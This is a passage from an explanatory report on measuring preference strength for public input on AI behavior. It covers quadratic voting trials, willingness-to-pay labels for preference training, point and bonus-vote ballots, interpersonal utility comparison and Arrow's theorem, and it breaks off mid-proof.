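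People spent about 132 seconds on the quadratic voting ballot and made five revisions on average, compared with 102 seconds and one revision on the Likert survey. Quarfoot and colleagues see the revisions as a sign of more careful thought. Some probably result from how people buy votes, because the software counted a revision whenever someone added a vote to the same issue after pausing for two seconds. But people also changed their answers on about a third of the issues, compared with a twelfth on the Likert survey, which suggests that many were comparing issues.

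Few respondents left an issue without a vote, perhaps because they wanted to use up their credits. Votes cast for that reason could seriously distort the results. In the earlier two-issue example, a participant who casts 9 votes on the jokes and 3 on medicines has 10 credits left. If the ballot includes a third question on which they have no opinion, they could spend 9 of those credits on three votes, and the question would appear to matter to them as much as medicines. Quarfoot and colleagues propose allowing fractions of a vote or refunding unused credits.

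Respondents rated their experience 7.9 out of 10 for the ballot and 8.5 for the Likert survey. Completion rates were similar, at 65% and 68%. In Cavaillé and colleagues' survey, 6% of respondents dropped out with the ballot and 1% with the other formats. Neither study suggests that most people find a ten-issue ballot unmanageable.

### Does the price have to be quadratic?

Both studies compared a budget with no budget, so they can't show whether the quadratic rule matters or whether any fixed budget would work as well. The Crowd Dynamics Lab tested this more directly in experiments that Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues published in 2021. The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them either Likert items or a quadratic ballot. In one experiment, participants judged which social causes deserved more government spending, and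 in another, which aspects of watching a video mattered most. They then divided a possible $35 lottery prize between themselves and the same options, which in the first experiment were represented by charities for each cause.

Quadratic answers matched the donations significantly better than Likert answers did, and medium and large budgets of credits worked better than small ones. Small budgets may have done worse partly because people can cast only whole votes. With 5 credits, a person can cast two votes on one issue and one on another, but cannot show that the first matters three times as much.

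The donation task may favor the ballot, however, because people divide a limited amount among the same options in both. Someone who likes to give every cause a little will do so with both credits and dollars, while a Likert scale doesn't bring out this habit. The ballot also had an advantage with Cavaillé and colleagues' abortion letters, which are a better check in this respect because writing a letter is nothing like spending credits.

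In a further experiment with preliminary results, the lab tried a budget with a flat price per vote, and quadratic prices with no budget. Neither differed significantly from Likert items in how well the answers matched donations, and the researchers conclude that a ballot needs both the budget and the quadratic price. The result without a budget is unsurprising, because prices can't restrain people who have unlimited credits. The evidence against flat prices is weaker, because the lack of a significant difference between the flat-price ballot and Likert items doesn't show that the quadratic ballot is better than the flat-price one. That would require comparing the two directly. In 2024, Cavaillé and colleagues still listed whether quadratic prices are better than flat ones as an open question.

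The answer matters in practice because cumulative voting, in which each vote uses the same number of points, is easier to understand than quadratic voting. Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, added both kinds of ballot to a Stanford platform that lets residents vote on public spending. Voters generally preferred simple methods, but they preferred cumulative voting to a simpler ballot that only ranked projects. People may therefore accept some extra effort to show how much they care.

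### Long ballots

Consultations may need to cover far more than ten issues. Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting on 107 bills in 2019, and a Taiwanese government competition used it on 136 proposals the same year. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Organize, Then Vote*, cite both cases as a reason to study how much mental effort these ballots take. In their laboratory study, 41 people voted on how to distribute public resources, with either 6 or 24 options. Some used an ordinary text ballot. Others first sorted each option into "Lean Positive", "Lean Neutral" or "Lean Negative", then voted with the options shown in those groups.

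Participants often described difficulty working out what they preferred and managing the budget. Those who sorted first spent more time on each option and moved around the list less, particularly when it was long, but changed their votes about as often. In interviews, they talked more about the broader effects of the options and less about the mechanics of voting. Cheng and colleagues interpret the extra time as deeper engagement, but it could also mean that sorting just adds work. With only about ten people in each condition, the study provides little evidence about how the effect depends on the length of the ballot. These results also don't show whether the final votes were closer to what participants cared about.

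Sorting seems well suited to consultations on AI, where many participants will be seeing the issues for the first time. But it may influence the result. Someone who has just put an option under "Lean Neutral" may feel they shouldn't spend credits on it, which would help with the problem of leftover votes but could hide a weak preference.

### Gender stereotypes in generated images

*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports on Inclusive.AI, a trial on the behavior of an AI system. The trial was part of an OpenAI program on democratic input to AI. Its 177 participants looked at images that OpenAI's generator DALL·E had made for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". Image generators often show the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man. Participants discussed this with a chatbot and with one another,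 then divided tokens among four options: keep the current model, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific flags or tags to requests.

The first round had 102 participants from countries in the Global South, such as Bangladesh and India, and the second had 75 blind people in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned them to a quadratic ballot or one they called "ranked". Despite its name, the ranked ballot also let people express how strong their preferences were, because they could split their tokens among the options in any proportion, with each token counting as one vote.

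Voting power also varied. Participants either had equal numbers of tokens, or a fifth of them held 80% of all tokens. Quadratic voting reduces the effect of this inequality. Suppose one person has 80 tokens and four others have 5 each. If each token counts as one vote, the first person controls 80% of the votes. If votes are the square root of tokens, and everyone backs a single option each, the first person has about 8.9 votes and the others about 2.2 each, so the first person's share falls to 50%.

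The voting method was associated with how people divided their tokens in the first round (Pillai's trace = 0.110, p = 0.02). The second-round association was weaker and could easily be chance (0.058, p = 0.38). Pillai's trace here measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the method was related to the four token shares together. When the researchers allowed the effect of voting method to depend on voting power, the first-round association fell to 0.076 (p = 0.11). This isn't strong evidence against an effect, because the lower figure appears to describe only the participants with unequal power, about half the sample. Voting power had no significant effect at the usual 5% level in either round, though Sharma and colleagues treat a second-round result with p = 0.08 as significant.

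The largest first-round difference was in the option to use additional information about the user. That option's share of tokens was 11 percentage points lower on the quadratic ballot. Only about half of that difference went to other options, because quadratic voters left about 13% of their tokens unassigned on average, compared with 7% for other voters.

Token shares can differ a lot even when votes are split in the same proportion. Suppose a participant wants to give one option three times as many votes as another. At a flat price, they spend 75% of their tokens on the first and 25% on the second. At a quadratic price, they spend 90% and 10%, because three votes cost nine times as much as one. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so the first-round association may partly reflect people adjusting to the price.

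The choice of ballot also had little visible effect on which option came first. In the first round, tracking and applying user preferences received the largest average share of tokens in all four groups. In the second round, flags and tags led in three groups, and tracking preferences led only in the group using the flat-price ballot with unequal power. These rankings are based on average token shares, not final vote counts.

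Sharma and colleagues put more weight on how participants perceived the process. Quadratic voters rated it 0.39 points fairer on the answer scale (p = 0.037), and the combination of quadratic voting and equal power made people more likely to feel that the method meaningfully included their voice (p = 0.003). But quadratic voters gave lower ratings for civil liberties (−0.20, p = 0.022) and participatory democracy (−0.22, p = 0.044). The researchers used ten scales for the quality of democracy, as well as other questions. With ten independent tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one will reach the 5% level even if the ballot has no effect, so the fairness result needs to be repeated.

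Sharma and colleagues claim that quadratic voting gave marginalized people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. The trial can't show this, because no group used one person, one vote. Every participant also belonged to one of the two marginalized groups, and the groups voted in separate rounds, so there was no majority for them to outvote.

The trial's ballot had several options but covered only one issue, so it also could not test the main advantage of credits, which is that people can give way on one issue to gain on another. It could show that a participant preferred flags to tracking by a wide margin, but not whether gender stereotypes mattered more to them than an issue such as privacy or medical accuracy.

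The trial measured how people allocated tokens and what they thought of the process. Sharma and colleagues do not report building a model that followed the winning option or testing whether participants preferred its images. One participant doubted that developers would act on the votes, citing commercial pressure and lack of time.

A more demanding trial would have participants vote on several real decisions under both majority rule and quadratic voting, and build a version of the AI system for each result. Participants could then use both versions without knowing which was which. If 60 of the 100 participants slightly preferred the majority-rule version and 40 strongly preferred the quadratic voting version, the researchers would still have to decide whether the 40 would gain more from their preferred version than the 60 would lose.

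## What do willingness to pay, points and stored votes measure?

To decide whether 40 people would gain more than 60 would lose, researchers need a unit for adding up gains and losses. One possible unit is money. A person's willingness to pay is the most they would give, or say they would give, for an improvement. Someone who would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another values the first five times as much, whereas a 5 on a rating scale doesn't necessarily mean five times as good as a 1. Organizers who want to avoid money can give everyone the same number of points or extra votes.

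### Putting a price on a better response

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, by Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum, proves in Theorem 4.1 that choices alone can't always identify the best model. Whitfill and Slocum then collected money values for a dataset called CardinalPrefs. For each of the more than 25,000 pairs of responses, one of five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, entered the most they would be happy to spend to get the better response instead of the worse one, though nobody had to pay. The annotators said this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response.

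In one pair with a high value (6.34), the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error code. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative. The dataset includes both sums of money and relative values, for which Whitfill and Slocum set one reference improvement at 1 and asked for the value of other improvements relative to it.

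To train on a stated sum w, they replace the usual win-or-lose loss with a squared error:

loss = (r(preferred) − r(rejected) − w)²

Suppose the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher. If the annotator's sum is 1, the loss is 0, and if it is 5, the loss is 16. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be 0.31 in both cases.

When many people value the same pair, the best-fitting lead is the average of the dollar amounts they name, with amounts for behavior B counted as negative. If each of the 100 participants names a dollar for every unit of utility, B leads by (120 − 60)/100, or 0.6, which is the average utility gap. But one person can move an average by any amount. If a single supporter of A names $1,000 instead of $1, A leads by 9.39.

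### How well do the sums work in training?

The clearest test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge which model they preferred overall. Ordinary DPO in effect favors the model that wins on more prompts, while training on the sums favors the model with the larger total. If an annotator would pay $5 for model 1's response to one prompt and $1 for each of model 2's responses to the other two, ordinary DPO favors model 2 and training on the sums favors model 1.

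Training on the sums selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. These add up to more than 100% because both methods got credit when an annotator had no overall preference. That must have happened in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, training on the sums selected the preferred model 32 times and ordinary DPO did so 4 times.

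This is good evidence that a person's sums reflect their own priorities across prompts, although two features of the experiment may exaggerate the effect. The annotators judged the models overall after naming their sums, so some may have reached that judgment by adding up the sums. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

A second experiment used simulated preferences to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The version trained on the size of each preference earned a 50% higher average reward than the version trained with ordinary DPO. However, the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. This gave the first version a large advantage, because it learned from the reward model's exact scores, while the DPO version learned only from which response scored higher. The experiment shows that accurate information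 about preference strength is useful, but it doesn't show that people can provide it.

The third experiment trained the same kind of model on CardinalPrefs itself:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Training on the sums |
|---|---|---|
| Favored the response the annotator preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated sums | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
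| Same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chatbot responses | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on the sums barely changed how often the model favored the right response, but the model did better on pairs that annotators valued highly and worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that ordinary DPO wastes training on stylistic improvements. That may be true for a general assistant, but people in a public consultation can object to style itself. For example, a participant may dislike religious jokes without disputing their accuracy.

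The Arena-Hard difference is about 55% in relative terms but only 2.1 percentage points. Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for it or for the other figures in the table. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the first row becomes 50.0% and 65.0%, and with a stronger one, both methods score 34.0%.

Whitfill and Slocum also report that training on the sums produced scores that predicted held-out sums with 56% less squared error than scores from ordinary DPO. This comparison favors the method that trained to predict sums. Suppose two improvements are worth $1 and $3 and a model scores them at 2 and 6. The scores have the correct ratio, but their average squared error is 5 because they aren't in dollars. A fairer test would put both sets of scores on the same scale first.

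The Bradley–Terry model applies the logistic curve to choices, and doesn't require the gaps to follow a logistic distribution across pairs. The distribution of the sums can therefore have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve without contradicting the model, although this difference has also been used as an argument against it.

The paper is also unclear about whether annotators had a fixed budget. A figure shows them dividing one among all the prompts, but the conclusion lists a fixed budget as future work and the instructions don't mention one. Without a budget, an annotator can name a high sum for every pair. Annotators also earned bonuses for accuracy, which Whitfill and Slocum measured by agreement between annotators. The bonuses gave annotators a reason to estimate what others would say instead of reporting how much they themselves cared.

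### Sums that nobody pays

People tend to name larger sums when they won't have to pay them, a tendency economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues for the claim that paid and unpaid answers usually aren't very different.

The bias matters less if everyone has it to the same degree. If all 100 participants double their sums, the totals become $240 for B and $120 for A, and B still wins. But if only A's supporters exaggerate, A wins once they name more than twice what they would really pay. People might also exaggerate more on some subjects than on others, perhaps because a high figure makes them look principled, and that would distort the measure of even one person's priorities.

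Economists can discourage exaggeration by making people pay. In one standard method, people state the most they would pay for the better item, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. Anyone who stated at least that price pays it and gets the better item, and everyone else keeps their money. People who overstate their limit risk paying more than the item is worth to them, and they risk missing a bargain if they understate it.

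Whitfill and Slocum say that real payments are difficult to arrange for language models. Payments for a rule that applies to everyone would be even harder to arrange. A participant could buy a better response to their own question, but if the AI system stops joking about religion, everyone who dislikes the jokes benefits, including those who paid nothing. Each of them therefore has a reason to understate how much they value the change and let the others pay.

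### The same gain at different levels of wealth

Even honest sums are hard to compare between people, because a dollar usually matters less to someone who has more of them. Economists often represent this by making the utility of money the natural logarithm of a person's wealth. If a person has wealth W and an improvement adds g to their utility, the most they would pay, p, is the sum that exactly cancels the gain:

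ln(W) − ln(W − p) = g, so p = W × (1 − e^(−g))

If an improvement adds 0.01 to each person's utility, someone with $10,000 would pay about $99.50 for it, and someone with $100,000 would pay about $995, ten times as much for the same gain.

Now suppose that A's supporters gain 0.01 each and B's supporters gain 0.03 each. If all 100 participants have $10,000, total willingness to pay is about $5,970 for A and $11,820 for B, so B wins. If A's supporters have $100,000 each instead, A's total rises to about $59,700 and A wins. A wins once its supporters are about twice as wealthy as B's.

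Wealth has much less effect on comparisons within one person's answers. The person with $10,000 would pay $99.50 for a gain of 0.01 and about $295.50 for a gain of 0.03, which is nearly three times as much for three times the gain. This suits Whitfill and Slocum's aim of learning one developer's priorities. They prove that, given enough data, training on the sums always selects the most preferred model, assuming that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person. That assumption is a reasonable approximation for small sums from one person. To pool several people's answers, they suggest dividing each annotator's sums by their standard deviation, which is one of several ways to set a common scale.

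### Equal points

An equal budget of points removes the effect of wealth. In the simplest version, each participant divides 100 points among the issues, and each point counts as one vote. If people divide their points in proportion to how much they care, the points measure relative intensity as well as quadratic credits do. In the earlier two-issue example, each participant cares three times as much about one issue as about the other, so each would split their points 75 to 25. Declining the religious jokes would win by 3,000 points to 1,500, and answering questions about medicines in full would win by 4,500 to 1,000.

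A participant who calculates will put all their points on the issue they care about most instead of dividing them this way. Suppose each point raises the chance of getting the preferred outcome by the same small amount, q, on either issue. For one of the forty who oppose the jokes, a point is worth 3q on the jokes and 1q on medicines, so moving a point from medicines to the jokes gains 2q. Each further point moved gains just as much, because q stays the same however many points are already on an issue, so the participant should move all of them.

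The same is true if the gaps are 3 and 2.9, so a strategic participant's points show which issue matters most to them but nothing about the others. Suppose there are several issues, and 99 participants care almost as much about medicines as about their top priority. If they all act strategically, they put no points on medicines. If the remaining participant puts medicines first, that person's 100 points decide the medicines question alone.

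As with credits, participants' expectations can also change how they allocate points. A participant who cares three times as much about the jokes as about medicines should still put all 100 points on medicines if they believe a point is four times as likely to affect the outcome there.

People who calculate have an advantage over people who don't. On the issue they care about most, people who calculate cast 100 votes each and people who divide their points in proportion cast 75.

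### How people spread their points

Cities have used point ballots for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. For example, Gdańsk and Strasbourg have given each voter 5 points, and Toulouse has given 7. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) had 180 students in Zurich vote on the same 24 fictional projects with six kinds of ballot.

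Few of the students concentrated their points as a strategic voter would. They spread 5 points over 3.5 projects on average, and 10 points over 5.2. The most common pattern with 5 points was to give 2 to one project and 1 each to three others. Students said a project's chance of winning had little influence on their votes, rating its importance at about 2 out of 5. But they earned more when projects they had supported won more of the budget, which may have encouraged them to support several.

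The number of points people have also affects how they divide them. The median student gave 60% of their points to projects in their preferred district when they had 5 points, and a smaller share when they had 10. In written comments, 33 students complained that the 5-point ballot was too coarse. Some apparently strong preferences may therefore result from rounding.

People's points were fairly consistent with their other answers. When students ranked five projects and then divided 10 points among them in the same session, 66% never gave a lower-ranked project more points than a higher-ranked one. A consultation with hundreds of participants can average out inconsistencies between points and rankings if they are random, but one person's points are a rough measure.

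The extra detail also made little difference to the outcome. Apart from the ballot on which students could approve any number of projects, all the formats produced similar winners, including one that only asked them to select five. Strength of preference changes the winner only when the people who care most favor a different option from the majority, and the students' preferences may not have followed that pattern.

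People generally like being able to express more about their preferences. In Yang and colleagues' study, students' ratings of how well a ballot captured their preferences strongly predicted which ballot they would recommend to a city, while ratings of ease barely predicted it. The two ballots they recommended most were ranking five projects and dividing 10 points among five selected projects. Wellings and colleagues also found a preference for points over rankings (75% to 19%), but among only 27 students. Those students rated the point ballot as more expressive, and the paper calls this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.15 is well above the usual threshold.

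*Participatory Budgeting with Cumulative Votes* (2020) suggests that voters who find it difficult to assign points could submit a simpler ballot that software converts into points. This makes voting easier, but the conversion adds information that the voter didn't provide. Yang and colleagues, for instance, converted rankings into 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, which assumes equal gaps between consecutive ranks.

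Some rating results also look real in aggregate but depend on what the points mean. Organizers might ask how an AI developer should divide its effort among accuracy, privacy and tone, and a participant might answer 50, 30 and 20. This shows what the participant considers ideal, but not how bad the alternatives are. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, consider three other ways to divide 100 points:

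| Alternative to 50, 30, 20 | Sum of the differences | Straight-line distance | Smallest share of an ideal amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | **18** | 12.7 | 82% |
| 43, 40, 17 | 20 | **12.6** | 85% |
| 43, 26, 31 | 22 | 13.6 | **86%** |

A different alternative, shown in bold, is best on each measure. Amster and colleagues tested these measures and two others by asking people in Israel to state their ideal budget and then choose between alternatives. No measure consistently predicted most people's choices. Many people judged an increase differently from a cut of the same size, and cared more about departures from the ideal on some items than on others. Organizers therefore can't assume that people would most like the result closest to their ideal points.

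### Stored votes

Another approach lets people concentrate their votes but limits how many they can move. In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008) analyze a ballot that gives each voter a stock of votes to distribute over a series of yes-or-no decisions. A minority can occasionally win by saving votes for the issues it cares about most, although the majority can usually outvote it.

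In a large electorate, a voter's best strategy under standard assumptions is to put all extra votes on one issue. Organizers can therefore simplify the ballot by giving each person one ordinary vote on each issue and one bonus vote to use on any issue. In the two-issue example, the forty opponents of the jokes use their bonus votes on that issue and win by 80 to 60. The sixty supporters use theirs on medicines and win that issue by 120 to 40. Each group wins the decision it cares about more, as with quadratic credits.

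The ordinary votes protect the majority. Even if every member of a minority uses the bonus vote on an issue and nobody in the majority does, the minority wins only if it makes up more than a third of the voters. In a group of 100, a minority of 30 would lose by 70 votes to 60, however strongly its members felt.

A bonus vote also shows only which issue a voter cares about most. If the forty had gaps of 1.1 on the jokes and 1 on medicines, they would still win the vote on jokes by 80 to 60, but they would gain only 44 units while the sixty would lose 60.

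Such errors can occur even if the ballot helps on average. Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, summarize a theoretical result for issues where nobody knows in advance which side is larger and neither side tends to care more. They measure the benefit of a ballot by how much better it does than a coin toss. Adding a bonus vote multiplies the benefit of majority rule by

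(K × m + h) / (m × (K + 1))

Here K is the number of issues, m is the average strength of preference and h is the average strength of each person's strongest preference. The result is above 1 when there are at least two issues and strengths vary. With four issues and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 0.5 and h is 0.8, so the benefit rises by 12%.

### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested the bonus vote and a simplified quadratic ballot on real political questions. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Respondents voted on four propositions then being prepared for the state ballot. These concerned bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure bonds. Respondents also divided 100 points among the propositions according to importance.

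The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of the two new ballots. One group received a bonus vote. The other could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three of 1.2, two of 1.5, or one of 2, with no more than one vote per proposition. As on a full quadratic ballot, concentrating votes reduced their total weight. But anyone who voted on two propositions had to give them equal weight, even if one mattered much more.

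The new ballots didn't change any of the results. Casella and Sanchez also simulated 10,000 other electorates from each group by drawing respondents at random, with repeats allowed. They measured benefit by the points that people on the winning side had given each proposition. The table uses respondents' actual votes. The best possible result counts as 100% and the expected result of a coin toss as 0%.

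| Result in the simulations | Bonus vote | Simplified quadratic ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible benefit under majority rule | 72% | 95% |
| Share under the new ballot | 80% | 98% |
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 35% |
| Of those, simulations in which total benefit fell | 28% | 36% |

Both ballots produced a higher average benefit than majority rule, but the differences are not statistically significant. The columns also aren't a fair comparison of the two ballots, because majority rule happened to leave more room for improvement in the bonus-vote group. When Casella and Sanchez combined the groups and simulated how people would use each ballot, the average shares were 94% for the bonus vote, 97% for the quadratic ballot and 90% for majority rule.

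*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008), an earlier test of the bonus vote, found that when minority preferences were particularly intense, a minority victory raised total benefit 85% to 95% of the time. The corresponding figure for the California respondents' actual bonus votes is 72%.

Most of the problem came from the immigration proposition. In the bonus-vote group, supporters gave it 4,340 points and opponents gave it 3,468, but supporters lost the ordinary vote by 129 to 125. Bonus votes could have reversed this, but 52 opponents used theirs on immigration and only 45 supporters did, so the proposition lost by 181 to 170. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019) reports that the opponents who used their bonus vote on immigration had given it 43.7 points on average and the supporters 55.9, but each bonus vote counted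 the same. The numbers are small enough that the imbalance in bonus votes may be chance.

Respondents also didn't always use the ballots as the theory recommends. Only 74% put their bonus vote on the proposition to which they had given the most points. On the quadratic ballot, 40% chose the single heaviest vote, although only 24% should have, based on their points. These respondents concentrated their votes too much, whereas the students in Zurich spread their points more than a calculating voter would. The way organizers present the options may therefore affect how strong people's preferences appear.

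Adding an ordinary vote on each proposition to the quadratic ballot would have made it safer. In simulations using respondents' actual choices, this reduced the share of runs with a minority victory from 35% to 22%. Total benefit fell in 36% of the minority-victory runs without the ordinary votes and in 17% with them. The average benefit hardly changed. Respondents might have voted differently if they had known about the ordinary votes, but a consultation on AI could easily try the change.

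All these measures of benefit depend on the 100 points that each respondent divided among the propositions. Casella and Sanchez gave everyone the same total so that differences in how people use a scale would not distort the results. The equal total, like an equal budget of credits, also removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

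## Can one person's strength of preference be compared with another's?

Equal budgets avoid the question of who cares more overall. Answering it would require organizers to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and many economists since the 1930s have denied that such comparisons are possible.

### The skeptical argument

A person's choices between gambles can show the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities. Suppose the AI system has a third option, making the religious jokes after a warning (behavior C), and a member of the minority gets a utility of 0 from A, 1 from C and 3 from B. This participant would be indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of B and a two-thirds chance of A, because the gamble's expected utility is also 1.

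In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that consistent choices between gambles determine a person's utility scale, but even these choices leave its zero and unit arbitrary.

A total across people, however, depends on the multiple. The constant doesn't affect which option has the larger total, because it adds the same amount to every option. But dividing the utilities of the 40 participants who prefer B by 10 reduces their total gain from 120 units to 12, while the 60 who prefer A still gain 60. A now has the larger total, although all 100 participants would make the same choices as before.

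If choices are the only evidence about utilities, no evidence can show whether A or B has the larger total. The claims about multiples and totals are mathematical, so a critic has to either find another kind of evidence or accept the conclusion and give another reason for preferring one multiple. Ratings and payments don't obviously qualify as another kind of evidence, because they are also things people do, and someone still has to say how much utility a slider point or a dollar represents for each person.

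### Meaningless, unknowable or a value judgment?

The best-known skeptic is the British economist Lionel Robbins. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes his 1932 claim that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". His reason was that introspection gives each of us access only to our own mind. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, had already written that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every feeling.

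Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), describes how economists then gave up comparing people's gains and losses, persuaded by Robbins and others under the influence of the logical positivists, who demanded that science stick to what observation can test. From the 1940s, welfare economics relied mainly on the Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This criterion can't rank A and B, because each leaves some of the 100 participants worse off than the other would.

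Skeptics about comparison may be making any of three claims, and each has different consequences for a consultation.

One view is that comparisons are meaningless because there is no fact about how one of the minority's units compares with one of the majority's. A total of 120 would then be neither right nor wrong. The skeptical argument establishes this only with the added principle that a statement is meaningless if no evidence could settle it. Few philosophers still accept that principle, which would also make many claims about the distant past meaningless.

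Another view is that comparisons are meaningful but nobody can know whether they are true. Organizers who believe this might use probabilities to compare average totals, but the result can depend on whose units they use. Suppose they think a minority unit is equally likely to be worth a quarter of a majority unit or a whole one. In the majority's units, A's total is 60 and B's is either 30 or 120, an average of 75, so B looks better. In the minority's units, B's total is 120 and A's is either 240 or 60, an average of 150, so A looks better. To avoid this, the organizers would need beliefs about the size of both units on some third scale. Coakley nevertheless argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* that the difficulty is one of knowledge, and that comparisons are not impossible.

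The remaining claim, that comparisons are value judgments, is closest to what Robbins came to say. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he wrote that his own comparisons were more like judgments of value than of verifiable fact, and that the assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction comes from outside economics. He didn't want economists to stop making that assumption, and he called the practical implications of his disagreement with other economists very slender.

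Governments act on such comparisons, for instance when they tax the rich at higher rates. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* points out that this is hard to reconcile with rejecting comparisons in theory, and describes economists who called comparability a value judgment but still accepted it as a basis for policy. Organizers who agree can add up the 100 participants' utilities, but they should present the exchange rate between those utilities as their own moral choice, not a finding of the survey.

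### Levels, gaps or both

"Comparing utilities" can mean comparing how well off two people are (their levels) or how much each gains from a change (their gaps). Someone can be much better off than another person and still gain more from the same change. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) complained that economists had considered only the extreme cases, in which utilities are either fully comparable or not comparable at all.

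Sen asks which changes to people's utility numbers would leave the information the same. A method for ranking options may then use only facts that stay true under all of those changes. For example, if each person's scale is arbitrary, multiplying one person's utilities by 10 must not change the ranking.

| What can be compared between people | Changes that leave the information the same | A method this allows |
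|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A different rescaling for each person | Always follow one particular person |
| Levels only | Any change that keeps all the numbers, across all people, in the same order | Choose the option whose worst-off person is best off |
| Gaps only | The same multiple for everyone, with a different constant for each person | Choose the option with the largest total |
| Levels and gaps | The same multiple and the same constant for everyone | Either of the last two, or a mixture of them |

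Maximin, the rule that picks the option with the highest utility for the worst-off person, requires comparing people's utility levels, and comparing the gaps between their utilities isn't enough. Suppose each of the sixty participants has a utility of 11 with A and 10 with B, and each of the forty has 5 with A and 8 with B. The gaps are still 1 and 3. The lowest utility is 5 under A and 8 under B, so maximin picks B. Adding 10 to both utilities for each of the forty leaves every gap unchanged, but the lowest utility is now 11 under A and 10 under B, so maximin picks A.

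Totals have the opposite problem, because knowing only who is better off than whom isn't enough to tell which total is larger. With the original numbers, B's total is 920 and A's is 860. Cubing every number keeps them in the same order, so it preserves any information about levels, but A's total becomes 84,860 and B's becomes 80,480.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also describe leximin, a refinement of maximin that compares the next-worst-off people when the worst-off are equally well off. Both rules require comparing people's levels of well-being, which public ratings of AI behavior don't measure. A participant who rates a response 10 out of 100 may be better off than one who rates it 90.

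List adds a kind of comparison that relies on a shared zero line, such as the line between pleasure and pain. The flag that let OpenAI's participants mark a response as unacceptable could serve as such a line if "unacceptable" meant the same thing to everyone. Organizers could then choose the response that the fewest people find unacceptable, without knowing how far above or below the line each person puts it.

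### Why measuring intensity doesn't escape Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a reasonable-looking list of requirements for group decisions is impossible to satisfy. His theorem covers any method of turning individual preferences into a group ranking of at least three options, for two or more people. It has these conditions:

- The method works for every possible combination of individual preferences.
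- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, that option ranks higher.
- The ranking of two options depends only on how people regard those two options.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow allowed methods to use only the order in which each person ranks the options. In 1970 Sen showed that the theorem still holds when the method has complete cardinal information about every person, as long as nothing is comparable between people. Organizers therefore could not satisfy Arrow's conditions just by measuring how much each person cares, even with perfect strength labels or perfectly honest answers about gambles.

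The condition about pairs means that the ranking of A and B can depend only on each person's utilities for A and B. Suppose a member of the minority has utilities of 0 and 3. Dividing by 30 and adding 2 turns these into 2 and 2.1. If this person's scale is arbitrary, both pairs carry the same information, so the method has to treat a gap of 3 like a gap of 0.1. The same is true of any two pairs of numbers in the same order, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can always turn one pair into the other. Since each person's scale is separate, the organizers can do this for all 100 participants at once. This leaves only the direction of each preference, which is the information Arrow started with.

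Under the condition about pairs, the ranking of A and B cannot depend on what anyone thinks of a third option, C. This rules out measuring a participant's gap between A and B against their gap between A and C, even though the ratio of the two gaps, such as three to one, stays the same under rescaling.

Arrow's result then applies. A group is decisive over a pair of options if it gets its way on that pair even when everyone else disagrees. The condition about unanimous preferences makes all 100 participants together decisive. A group that is decisive over one pair is decisive over every pair. Suppose a group can get A ranked above B, and its members prefer A to B and B to C, while everyone else puts B first. A ranks above B because the group wants it, and B ranks above C because everyone prefers B to C. So A ranks above C, whatever the others think about A and C. Similar steps show that the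 group is decisive over all the other pairs.

Next, split a decisive group into two parts, X and Y, and suppose people have these preferences:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

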